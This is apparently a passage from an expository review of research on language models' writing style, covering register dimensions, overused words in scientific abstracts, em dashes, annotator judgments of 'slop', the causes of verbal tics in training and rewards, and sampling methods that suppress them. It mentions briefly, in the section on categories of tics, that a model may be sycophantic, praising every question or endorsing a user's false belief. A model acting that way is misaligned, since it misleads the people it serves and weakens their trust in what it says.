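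A detector could also name Claude because it can't recognize the new model. Desai and colleagues therefore looked at the cues and found that the detectors reported Claude's dry wit far more often in Kimi K3 than in earlier Kimi models. A separate statistical analysis of style showed the same change. Ko and colleagues' method had already assigned 85.2% of Kimi K2.6's texts to Claude, but its only other options were GPT and Gemini, so K2.6 may have had a recognizable style of its own that was closer to Claude's than to those of the other two.

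### Biber's dimensions

Linguists derived dimensions of style from text long before chatbots existed. In *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988), Douglas Biber counted 67 features of grammar and vocabulary in texts from many genres and factor-analyzed the counts. The features include tenses, pronouns, passives, average word length and "downtoners" such as "barely" and "slightly". Biber interpreted each factor by the purpose its features serve and obtained six dimensions. Researchers usually express the feature counts as rates. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (2026), for example, uses rates per 1,000 tokens.

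| Dimension | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | involved | informational |
| 2 | narrative | non-narrative |
| 3 | reference that depends on the situation | explicit reference |
| 4 | open persuasion | neutral exposition |
| 5 | abstract | non-abstract |
| 6 | elaborated on the spot | integrated |

The first dimension separates "involved" texts, such as conversation, from "informational" texts, such as academic articles. "I think you'll like it, because it's really easy" is involved because it has "I" and "you", the present tense, contractions and a private verb, which describes a mental state, such as "think" or "believe". "The evaluation of the proposal identified serious limitations in the methodology" is informational because it has many nouns, long words and prepositions. Speakers address a listener and have little time to plan, while article writers can pack more content into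 each sentence.

To score a text, a researcher standardizes each count against a reference collection, adds the values for involved features, and subtracts those for informational ones. The following example gives invented counts per 1,000 words for only four features, in three texts that continue the same podcast transcript.

| Feature | Reference average (standard deviation) | Person | Model A | Model B |
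|---|---|---|---|---|
| "you" and "your" | 10 (10) | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| private verbs | 18 (10) | 28 | 13 | 8 |
| present-tense verbs | 80 (30) | 110 | 80 | 80 |
| nouns | 180 (40) | 160 | 220 | 180 |
| **Score** | | **4.0** | **−1.0** | **−1.0** |

The person's standardized values are 1.5, 1, 1 and −0.5, so the score is 1.5 + 1 + 1 + 0.5 = 4. Both models are five points more informational than the person.

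A researcher with new texts can run a new factor analysis or reuse Biber's factors and loadings, as *Computational Register Analysis and Synthesis* (2019) explains. Reusing them makes studies comparable, and every score already has an interpretation, but the researcher has to assume that the old dimensions suit the new texts.

### Models on Biber's dimensions

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, reused Biber's dimensions to test how well 16 models imitate human style. They gave each model the first 500 words of a human text and compared its continuation with what the human author wrote next. The English part used 500 texts and the Czech part 676, as the team reports in *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025). For Czech, they used eight dimensions previously derived from 137 features of Czech texts.

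Human style also changes in the course of a text. The second parts of the English texts were on average 1.5 points more informational than the first. Milička and colleagues therefore measured a model's shift on each dimension as

b = d̄ / SE

where d̄ is the average difference between the human and the model's continuation, and SE is the standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts. Because a standard error shrinks as the number of texts grows, b can look enormous. With 500 texts, a shift of 50 standard errors is about 2.2 standard deviations.

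In English, most models wrote in a more informational, more explicit and less abstract style than the human texts. The shift toward explicit reference was the most consistent and often very strong, so this dimension seems the hardest to imitate. Models stayed close to the human texts on the narrative dimension and the sixth dimension, elaboration.

Base models often imitated style better than instruction-tuned ones. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to human English overall, with shifts about as large as those between the two parts of the human texts. Its instruction-tuned version failed on some texts, which had nearly identical scores on the involved and persuasive dimensions. Davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, did well on explicit reference, where most other models failed.

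All models did worse in Czech. The best, Claude 3 Opus, had a combined shift of nearly 40, which even the worst models in English barely exceeded. The figures for the two languages are not strictly comparable, because the Czech sample was larger and its combined figure covers eight dimensions instead of six. Together, these differences make shifts of the same typical size look about a third larger in Czech (√(676/500) × √(8/6) = 1.34), which is far too little to explain the gap between the best models in the two languages. The researchers couldn't properly compare base and tuned models in Czech because davinci-002 and Llama failed to produce usable text.

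Changing the prompt affected the scores more than changing the sampling temperature did. With ChatGPT's long default instructions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored more like GPT-4 and GPT-4o than like itself with a short instruction. A model's position on these dimensions therefore describes the model and its prompt together.

*How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), a newer study, suggests that the shift toward informational writing persists but that other shifts depend on the genre. Every model tested was less involved, and so more informational, than people in spoken conversation. All but one were more narrative than people in academic texts, while some were less narrative than people in creative writing. *Register alignment of ChatGPT generated academic texts* (2026) likewise reports that ChatGPT largely matched the style of journal articles but matched that of textbooks less closely,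 especially in biology.

### Grammar that separates models from people and from each other

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, used Biber's features without combining them into dimensions. They gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3 about 500 words of a human-written text and asked for 500 more in the same style. The texts came from six genres, including fiction, news and speech. Removing refusals and unusable answers left 8,290 texts that all six models had continued.

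GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as people, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." It used nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") 2.1 times as often, and passives that don't name the agent about half as often. The instruction-tuned Llama models also used more participial clauses and nominalizations than people, while the base versions were much closer to human rates. Larger models were generally no closer to people than smaller ones.

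These counts help explain the results of Milička and colleagues. In Biber's analysis, nominalizations and phrasal coordination (joining two nouns or adjectives with "and") count toward explicit reference, and passives count toward abstract style. GPT-4o used phrasal coordination 1.9 times as often as people. A model with GPT-4o's habits would therefore move toward explicit and non-abstract writing, as most models did.

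A trait dimension has to distinguish between models, so features that vary with the model are more promising for trait research than habits all chatbots share. *A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (2026) examined 284 features and found that some differences from human text, such as in the richness of vocabulary, hold across models and subjects, while others depend on the setting. In the data of Reinhart and colleagues, both GPT-4o models used downtoners more often than people did, and all four Llama models used them less. The Llama models joined whole clauses with "and" or "but" more often than people did, and the GPT-4o models did so less often.

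A classifier using 66 features attributed texts to one of the six models or to the human writers with 66% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model, and it classified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human. The 66% is not directly comparable to the 97.1% reported by Sun and colleagues, because their classifier saw the full text of answers that the chatbots had written in their own style. In this study, the models were imitating someone else, and three pairs of them differed only in size.

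### Dimensions made for human genres

Biber's dimensions, like Big Five questionnaires, were not made for chatbots. His 67 features leave out bold text, headings and bullet points, although Sun and colleagues could identify the chatbots they studied from formatting alone 73% of the time. The features also leave out aphorisms, invented sources and quiet endings.

Features that occur together in human genres may also occur separately in models. In the invented example, models A and B both score −1.0, but A's score comes from extra nouns and B's from fewer private verbs and less "you". Among people these features usually change together, because conversation and academic prose differ in all of them. If they vary independently among chatbots, the involved dimension combines two traits and hides the difference between A and B.

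A score can also be misleading. Biber's narrative dimension includes present participial clauses, which are common in fiction. A model that overuses them will score as more narrative even when it summarizes a chemistry experiment. This may be one reason nearly all models scored as more narrative than people in academic texts.

The six dimensions seem to lose some of the information that identifies a model. Milička and colleagues found that models from the same developer usually did not group together, while Reinhart and colleagues could separate GPT-4o from Llama quite well using the individual features. Part of the reason may be that Milička's team compared successive generations, which differ more than two sizes of one model do.

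A new factor analysis can still find dimensions similar to the old ones. In *Dimensions of Register Variation in Contemporary German*, Costa and Berber Sardinha derived five factors from more than 3,000 German texts, and one again separated involved from informational language. This suggests that the dimension reflects something general about human communication, but not that it is a major difference between models. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) is more relevant because it derives three dimensions from 20 of Biber's features in human and ChatGPT texts, but it covers only one model.

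Researchers could instead take texts that many releases wrote in response to the same prompts and analyze them the way Zhao and colleagues analyzed the words in agents' logs. Analyzing each genre separately would show whether the factors persist when the task changes. The features should also include formatting and the cues that Desai and colleagues collected. However, if some models copied their style from others, the sample would contain fewer independent subjects than models. For example, Kimi K3 and Claude would not be independent if Kimi K3 learned to write from Claude.

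## Overused words and how an excess is measured

Sun and colleagues found that a simple program could recognize ChatGPT partly by words such as "certainly" and "overall". Readers call such words verbal tics when a model uses them unnecessarily. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". They distinguish seven categories, from single words to habits that shape a whole answer.

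| Category | Typical pattern | Use that would not be a tic |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical preference | "delve", "intricate" | the word makes a necessary distinction |
| Stock framing | the same opening, summary or offer to continue | a summary that helps with a long answer |
| Rhetorical template | formulaic contrasts, inflated significance | a contrast that advances the argument |
| Praise and validation | routine approval of any question or plan | praise in proportion and with reasons |
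| Canned empathy | the same reassurance for different troubles | reassurance that addresses the particulars |
| Local repetition | repeated clauses or explanations | repetition that teaches or sums up |
| Excessive elaboration | preambles, headings, caveats, restatements | detail that repays the reading effort |

Verbal tics can overlap with sycophancy, but the two require different evidence. Counting phrases can reveal that a model praises every question, though that model may still correct the user's mistakes. A model may also endorse a false belief in a single sentence that contains no overused phrase, which only a check of the facts can reveal.

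### Why a count is not enough

A high count alone doesn't show that a word is overused, because a medical paper may need "renal" on every page and a long answer has more room for any phrase. Wu and colleagues therefore propose measuring both the share of a model's responses that contain a pattern and the share in which a human annotator judges at least one use of it unnecessary or inappropriate. If 60 of 200 answers open with praise and annotators find it unwarranted in 45, the two shares are 30% and 22.5%.

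Even the first measure needs a baseline, because people use these words too. Researchers have compared word use in current texts with an earlier trend, and word use in models' texts with that in human texts written for the same purpose.

### Excess over an earlier trend

Epidemiologists estimate a pandemic's death toll by comparing actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) applied this idea to 15.1 million English abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The abstracts date from 2010 to 2024, a period that includes ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

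For each word, p is the share of 2024 abstracts that contain it at least once. The expected share q continues the rise from 2021 to 2022 for two more years, or stays at the 2022 level if the word was not rising:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

The excess ratio is r = p/q, and the excess gap is δ = p − q.

For "delves", the ratio was 28.0. If the trend predicted the word in 1 of every 10,000 abstracts, it would have appeared in 28, a gap of only .0027. For "potential", the gap was .052. If 20% of abstracts had contained the word in 2021 and 20.5% in 2022, the predicted share q would be .205 + 2 × .005 = .215. The observed share would then be .267 and the ratio only 1.24. The shares in both examples are invented, but the ratio of 28.0 and the gap of .052 are real. A ranking by gap would miss "delves", and a ranking by ratio would miss "potential", which turned up in far more additional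 abstracts.

Kobak and colleagues counted a word as excess if its gap was above .01 or its ratio was above a threshold, which was higher for rarer words. They found 454 excess words in 2024, compared with a pandemic peak of 190 in 2021. Nearly all the pandemic words were content words, such as "remdesivir", while nearly all the 2024 words were style words. Two thirds of the 379 style words were verbs. The researchers labeled words as content or style without seeing the year, so the difference between the years is good evidence that new research topics did not cause the change.

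The gap also gives a minimum for the share of abstracts written with AI help. If chatbots caused the whole excess of "potential", they must have processed at least 5.2% of the abstracts. Sets of words give a higher minimum, because an abstract counts if it contains any word in the set. A set of 291 rare words gave a minimum of 13.6%, and a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights", gave 13.4%, for an average of 13.5%.

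Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, show why the true share is higher. Some assisted texts contain no marker word, and others would have contained one anyway. If β is the share of assisted texts and m is the share of those that contain the marker, then

p = (1 − β)q + βm, so β = (p − q)/(m − q)

Nobody can observe m directly, but it is at most 1, so β must be at least (p − q)/(1 − q). In December 2025, "these" appeared in 50% of the abstracts in PubMed Central, an archive of full papers, against an expected 33%. The gap is .17, but this formula gives a higher minimum of .17/.67, or 25%. If a set of words is so broad that nearly every assisted text contains at least one of them, m is close to 1 and the minimum becomes an estimate of β. By this method, 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 showed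 signs of AI assistance. The figure for full papers is higher because one assisted passage is enough for a paper to count.

These estimates depend heavily on the expected share. For all of 2025, 95% of full papers contained at least one of 251 markers, and the estimate from that set was 68%, which implies an expected share of about 84%. If people had picked up the words in their own writing and raised the expected share to 90%, the same formula would give 50%.

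### Comparison with matched human text

A matched baseline compares a model's text with human text on the same task. Reinhart and colleagues, for example, had models continue passages written by people. This kind of baseline can describe one known model, while a trend in published papers mixes all the models their authors used. According to Wu and colleagues, Juzek and Ward used both baselines in 2024 to identify 21 overused words, pairing trends in scientific abstracts with a comparison of human abstracts and abstracts written by GPT-3.5.

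*Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares the same articles before and after revision by GPT-4o mini, and uses the changes to estimate how much AI has affected Wikipedia. For example, if a word normally occurs 100 times per million words, and 150 times after revision, then revision of 2% of Wikipedia's text would explain a rise to 101. The paper combines many words, subtracts the trend from before ChatGPT, and estimates an effect of about 1% in some categories of article. The results vary with the choice of words.

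The main weakness of this baseline is that the researcher has to guess which models people use and what they ask for. Holzwarth and colleagues point to two studies that used sample texts from models to estimate the share of computer science abstracts from early 2024 that showed AI influence. One estimate was 35% and the other was 18%.

### Korean abstracts

Lee (2026), in *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts*, used both baselines to look for overused words in Korean. The study covers 398,296 abstracts from 2,282 journals, published from 2018 to August 2026. Korean verbs have many written forms, so software reduced each word to its dictionary form before counting. Lee calculated the expected shares by fitting a straight line to the data from 2018 to 2022.

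As a negative control, Lee applied the method to 2022, which should have shown almost no effect. At first the phrase "conclusion and suggestions" appeared 33 times as often as expected, because some journals had begun to print section headings inside abstracts. After Lee excluded these headings, no style word exceeded its expected share by one percentage point or more. The results for 2026 are far outside that range.

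| Korean word, in translation | Expected in 2026 | Observed in 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| suggest, imply | 5.3% | 21.4% | 4.0 |
| be confirmed | 7.4% | 21.5% | 2.9 |
| structural | 2.5% | 15.1% | 6.0 |
| mere, simple | 1.1% | 12.3% | 11.0 |
| look into | 5.7% | 1.3% | 0.24 |

The change began in late 2024. In the English abstracts of the same articles, it had begun a year earlier.

For the matched comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote 100 Korean abstracts of normal length from the titles of older articles. It used "suggest" in 27% of them, close to the 22% in real abstracts from 2026, and never used "look into". It used "structural" in only 2%, so this model's word use does not explain why that word became so common. When the model only polished existing abstracts, "suggest" rose from 9% to 11%, which indicates that drafting changes vocabulary much more than light editing.

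Some of the rise may also reflect new subject matter. Lee's minimum estimate of the share of 2026 abstracts processed with AI was 33.0% using the full set of rising words, but 14.7% using only the words that three language models all classified as style.

The Korean words are mostly formal academic verbs and adjectives, not translations of "delve". Some habits do appear across languages, however. Lee cites a comparison of news text in 34 languages, in which GPT-4.1 overused a verb meaning "emphasize" in 24. The Korean phrase "beyond a mere X", which resembles the English "not just X but Y", rose from 0.12% of abstracts in 2019 to 4.93% in 2026. Languages may therefore share the meaning or sentence pattern of an overused expression without sharing the word, so researchers need to build a new list for each language instead of translating the English one.

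### How the English list has changed

Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, tracked 80 terms in 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI. The table gives the share of articles that contain each word.

| Word | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| intricate | 1.6% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
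| crucial | 30.0% | 41.7% | 59.5% | 60.6% |
| underscores | 0.7% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| enhance | 29.2% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| moreover | 3.8% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

Thirty of the 80 terms became less common in 2025. The list included "moreover" because the researchers had asked ChatGPT and Gemini for words that models overuse. The models' answers also included "furthermore", "thus" and "importantly". All four words have become less common since 2021, so asking models which words they overuse is no substitute for counting the words.

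A model's habits also include avoiding certain words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,484 words in 2.5 million papers. Of these words, 796 surged after 2022, 71 rose and then fell, and 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen".

Even "delve", the best-known marker word, is absent from most texts. It reached only 8.1 uses per million words in engineering abstracts, according to *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026). In 2025, marker words as a group were still about twice as frequent as projected, although they declined during the year.

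Publicity is one likely reason for the decline of "delve", which authors can easily delete. Geng and Trotta found that some words stopped spreading in preprints after March 2024, once people had identified them as signs of AI, while less discussed ones kept becoming more common. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (Gray, 2025) therefore uses markers that publicity had apparently not affected, such as "crucial" and the word "these", which few authors would think of deleting.

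New models are another likely reason. In Lee's tests, GPT-4o mini, a model from 2024, used the Korean word for "contribute" in 77% of its abstracts. Two OpenAI models from 2026 used it and similar words in 1% to 6%. In published abstracts, use of "contribute" fell from 11.9% in 2025 to 7.8% in 2026. A newer model checked against a list of tics from 2024 can therefore seem to have none when it has different ones.

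The em dash became common later than the overused words did. Pew Research Center analyzed 490,000 English web pages and reported the following rates per 10,000 words, averaged over six months.

| Feature | Start of 2023 | Start of 2025 | Mid-2025 | Start of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Em dash | 5.8 | 6.3 | 8.6 | 11.2 |
| AI-typical vocabulary | 11.9 | 24.8 | 28.2 | 26.0 |
| Negative parallelism ("not X but Y") | 0.9 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.4 |

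*Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that em dashes have become more common in medical preprints, and *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) reports the same for press releases from the US Congress. Both papers note that most keyboards have no em dash key, so people need a shortcut or autocorrect to type one, while a model produces it as easily as a comma.

A rise in the count of a single character, such as the em dash, can reflect a change in file formats as well as in writing. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, counted no em dashes in some years because of how the papers were scanned. Counting em dashes, en dashes and hyphens used as dashes together gave a much steadier rate, between 0.68 and 1.41 per 1,000 tokens.

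### Do readers agree on what is bad?

Word counts can't show whether a use was unwarranted. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) studied how people make such judgments about "slop", a popular term for low-quality AI text. They asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define it, and derived seven categories from the answers. Three professional copy-editors then used these categories to mark problem passages in news articles and short answers to search queries, and judged whether each text was slop overall.

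The table shows how well they agreed on which categories applied to a text. Gwet's AC₁ is read like kappa but is less sensitive to how rare a label is.

| Category | Main concern | Kappa | AC₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | little substance for the length | .17 | .55 |
| Relevance | material off the topic | .17 | .24 |
| Factuality | errors and inventions | .18 | .75 |
| Bias | one-sided or subjective language | .15 | .73 |
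| Structure | repetition and templates | .13 | .15 |
| Coherence | poor organization | .11 | .51 |
| Tone | unnatural, wordy or unsuitable language | .01 | .24 |

The high AC₁ values for factuality and bias come largely from texts that the editors agreed had no such problem. Agreement was poor by both measures on structure and tone, the categories closest to verbal tics. Kappa for each pair of editors ranged from −.12 to .11 on whether a text was slop overall. The editors agreed better on where the problems were, since 64% to 80% of the passages one editor marked overlapped with another's.

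Automatic measures did not match the editors' overall judgments well. The best one, which used only grammatical features, scored a randomly chosen slop text above a randomly chosen other text 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Three model judges, including GPT-5, agreed with people no better than chance. They called 3% to 8% of texts slop, while people called about a third slop. However, no automatic measure could match all the editors, because they disagreed so much with each other.

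GPT-5's high scores on news articles are about what random marking would produce. When asked about each category separately, GPT-5 marked at least one problem in 80% of the articles, and the editors did so in 82%. Its precision was .81 and its recall .83. A program that marked 80% of the articles at random would have a precision of .82 and a recall of .80.

In research on tics, the share of responses that contain a phrase is much easier to measure reliably than the share in which the phrase is unwarranted. Wu and colleagues recommend giving annotators examples of both appropriate and inappropriate use, and reporting how much the annotators agree.

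### Models, authors and editors

A published text is what remains after a model, an author and perhaps an editor have worked on it. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 85% of papers from South Korea in 2025 showed AI assistance, compared with 28% of those from the United Kingdom. Some of this difference may come from editing. Kobak and colleagues suggest that native English speakers may use chatbots just as often but be better at spotting and removing unnatural words.

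People may also start using these words themselves. Lee cites a study of podcasts and academic talks in which words that ChatGPT favors abruptly became more common in spontaneous speech after its release. The Korean abstracts offer some evidence that this is not the main cause in writing. In 2026, the plain verb "take a look at" appeared in 7.3% of abstracts that contained a rising marker and in 12.7% of the others. If authors were picking up new words one at a time, the old verb should decline less sharply in the abstracts with a marker. The pattern fits better with a model rewriting whole texts, though an author who had adopted the entire style would produce it too.

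Published text rarely shows which model the author used, and this is the most serious limit for the study of traits. Suppose that model A uses "underscore" in 40% of its texts and model B in 10%. If A's share of AI-assisted writing grows from 50% to 80% and B produces the rest, the share of those texts containing the word rises from 25% to 34%, although neither model has changed.

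## Verbal habits of models: spread, causes and removal

To link a verbal tic to a particular model, researchers have to collect text from that model. Such text also shows whether the tic distinguishes models from one another or only from people.

### Tics that models share

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, collected creative writing from 67 models and compared it with human text. For each word or phrase p, they calculated

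ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

where f is its frequency. They then listed each model's 120 most overused words and 40 most overused three-word phrases. "Flickered" was on the lists of 66 models (98.5%) and "muttered" on those of 55. The most widespread phrase, "voice barely above a whisper", was on 68.7% of the lists. Some shared words may not be tics. "Containment" and "addendum" were each on about three quarters of the lists, probably because some prompts called for a kind of online horror story that imitates laboratory reports.

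The ratio can be very large for words people rarely use. Gemma 3 12B, for example, wrote the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people do.

When Paech and colleagues grouped the models by how similarly they ranked their overused words and phrases, models from the same family tended to group together. So although all the models share much of this vocabulary, how they rank it depends partly on their family.

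*Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (Hamilton and Mimno, 2026) found a similar mix of shared and individual habits. Four small models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, each wrote 5,000 stories in response to requests no more specific than "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and the name "Elias" in 26.5%. All four models used nearly all of the common words, but their favorite names differed. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

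The similarity goes beyond single words. For *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), people judged which of two stories was more similar to a third. They found models' stories more alike than human ones, especially when the same model had written them.

How often a sentence pattern appears depends heavily on genre. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) counted the pattern "not X, but Y" in texts by people and by three sizes of Claude. In speeches, the models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words and people used it 14.9 times. In informal answers to questions, the models used it 1.3 times and people 8.2 times. Neither difference would remain significant after correcting for the seven genres tested.

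The counts are also doubtful. When the program was tested on Italian text, 82% of its hits in model texts were genuine, but only 17% of its hits in human texts were. If it is equally inaccurate in English, the true rates would be about 27 for models and 2.5 for humans in speeches, and 1.1 and 1.4 in informal answers. The models' excess in speeches would then be much larger than reported, and their shortfall in informal answers would almost disappear. With or without this correction, the same models use the pattern far more in speeches than in informal answers, so a model's rate in speeches is weak evidence of its rate in general.

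### Preferences of human raters

Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, examined possible causes of overused words. The 21 words they studied were much rarer in scientific abstracts, news text and Wikipedia than in abstracts by GPT-3.5, so the frequencies in its training text probably don't explain the excess. One theory was that "delve" came from raters in countries such as Nigeria, so they also checked whether the words were common in some variety of English. No variety stood out, but most of the samples held only about a million words. That may be too few to detect a difference for "delve", which occurred less than once per million words in PubMed abstracts from 2020.

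A comparison of the base and chat versions of Llama 2, which share an architecture, tested the role of model design. For the base model, human and ChatGPT abstracts were about equally predictable (1.62 and 1.63 on a measure of uncertainty per word). For the chat model, ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones (0.89 against 1.05). This points to post-training as a source of the overused words, although ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in other ways that could affect predictability.

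If post-training is the cause, raters may have favored these words. Juzek and Ward asked 201 people in India to choose between two ChatGPT versions of an abstract, one with at least three of the words and one with none. Participants showed no significant preference overall, but when "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they tended to choose the other version, perhaps because they recognized the word as a sign of AI. The researchers had instructed ChatGPT to use particular words, which may have made those versions worse.

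Juzek and Ward (2025) avoided both problems in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They first had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 abstracts. The tuned version used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, and the base version used it 0.6 times. For "underscore", the rates were 124.9 and 4.3. They scored each word based on its percentage increase.

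The tuned model then wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, without being told which words to use. The researchers removed versions with the 21 well-known words and chose 30 pairs from the rest that had similar lengths but very different total scores. They recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and 10% in Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in such regions. After the researchers excluded careless participants, 4,039 choices remained, and 52.4% of them favored the version with more of the high-scoring words (p < .01).

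This p-value overstates the evidence because it is based on treating all the choices as independent, although each participant made up to 20. Juzek and Ward also ran a regression that allows for this, but they used it to test whether the preference differed from 0% instead of 50%. Its z-value of 33.2 implies a standard error of 1.6 percentage points (52.4/33.2). The observed 52.4% is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which gives p = .13. The study is consistent with a slight preference for these words but does not establish one.

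Even a slight preference could have a noticeable effect. Under the standard formula for preference training, ideal training multiplies the original odds between two answers by exp(d/β), where d is the difference in reward and β limits how far the model can move from its starting point. A preference of 52.4% corresponds to d = ln(.524/.476) = .096. With β = .1, a common setting, the odds of the favored version rise by a factor of exp(.96), or 2.6. This is far smaller than the rise in "nuanced", which was more than 80-fold.

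### Is post-training to blame?

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) disputes that post-training causes the typical AI style. The study measures 24 features, including headings, punctuation and phrases such as "delve into", in essays by 13 models. On average, headings were 169 times as frequent in these essays as in large collections of mostly human text, and semicolons were 3% as frequent. Model size did not significantly predict how far a model departed from these collections (rank correlation .21), though with 13 models a moderate relationship could easily go undetected.

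Mahapatra also compared four base models with their tuned versions and found no significant difference. The proposed explanation is that users mostly ask for formal explanations, which contain many headings and lists, and that one heading makes another more likely. This may account for part of the excess, since the comparison text included many other genres. But the average ratio of model to human use more than doubled after tuning in three of the four pairs, and in one it rose from 8 to 105. With so few pairs and such uneven features, the lack of significance is weak evidence that post-training has no effect.

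The title's claim that training objectives matter more than scale also draws on an experiment with four models of 410 million parameters. Mahapatra changed the quantity that training minimizes to

L = L_CE − λH

where L_CE is the usual penalty for predicting the next word badly and H is the entropy, or spread, of the predicted probabilities. A larger λ rewards the model for keeping more options open.

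| λ | Average ratio to human use | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 54 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 239 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 787 |

Mahapatra recommends λ = 5 because it gave the most varied text, but the model's perplexity of 787 at that setting means it had become very bad at predicting text. Setting λ = 0.1 brought the model closer to human rates and made its predictions only slightly worse. An average near 1 can also result from some features being far above 1 and others far below it. The experiment shows that the objective can change a small model's style, but not that it explains the habits of large models.

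### Tracing a habit to its source

Hamilton and Mimno searched for the source of the lighthouse stories in OLMo 3's training data, which the Allen Institute for AI has published. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in the post-training data contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the sample conversations, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers. "Elias" occurred 2.7 times per million words in recent novels, 52.7 times in the post-training stories and 2,428 times in the stories the four models wrote.

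Post-training therefore seems to amplify a pattern already somewhat overrepresented in its data. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models toward such stories because the stories avoid adult content and copyrighted characters. They did not retrain OLMo without the 3,053 stories, which would have directly tested the stories' influence.

A developer can examine the rewards as well as the data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company investigated its models' growing habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. The company later found that "Nerdy", an optional playful personality, produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Nerdy responses therefore averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses.

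OpenAI then compared answers that used these words with answers to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the data sets it checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style was higher for the answers that used them. Mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instruction, so the habit had spread beyond the setting where OpenAI rewarded it. OpenAI later used some of the models' answers as training examples, which could reinforce the habit.

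In March 2026, OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because its training had started before OpenAI found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction against the habit in Codex.

This is the best evidence here for the cause of a particular tic, although OpenAI did not publish an experiment that changed only the reward. It also shows that a tic can arise without raters liking the word, since the company meant to reward a playful style. The habit extended to raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, so the model had apparently learned a kind of metaphor as well as a word.

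### How to remove a habit

An instruction is the simplest remedy, and it works for some habits. In Boggia's Italian tests, a one-line instruction reduced "not X, but Y" by half to nearly three quarters. Training a small set of added weights removed the pattern almost entirely, and Boggia could adjust the strength of those weights to match the human rate. But in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, telling models what to avoid and changing the temperature both did little to make their stories more varied. It may be easier to suppress one recognizable pattern than to reduce general sameness.

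People who can control how a model picks its words can also ban tokens, the pieces of text a model writes one at a time. This is a crude method. If a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" plus "atonic", a ban on the first token also blocks every other word that starts with it. Paech and colleagues instead wait until a banned pattern is complete:

1. The model writes as usual, while a program stores the probabilities of the possible tokens at each position.
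2. The program checks the text for banned words, phrases and sentence patterns.
3. If it finds one, it goes back to the pattern's first token and multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
4. It draws a new token from those that are still plausible, for example those at least a tenth as probable as the leading candidate.
5. If it draws the same token again, it lets the pattern stand, which prevents an endless loop.

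Suppose that after "Princess" the probability of "Elara" is .60 and that of "Nadia" is .10. With s = .2, the probability of "Elara" drops to .006. This is less than a tenth of the probability of "Nadia", so "Elara" is no longer a candidate. In an example from Paech and colleagues, the user wants an essay on tapestry weaving. "Tapestry" drops from .99 to .0099, but the next candidate, "mural", is at only .0005, so "tapestry" stays.

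At full strength, this method removed all the banned patterns without lowering the quality scores. But it reduced writing speed by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000.

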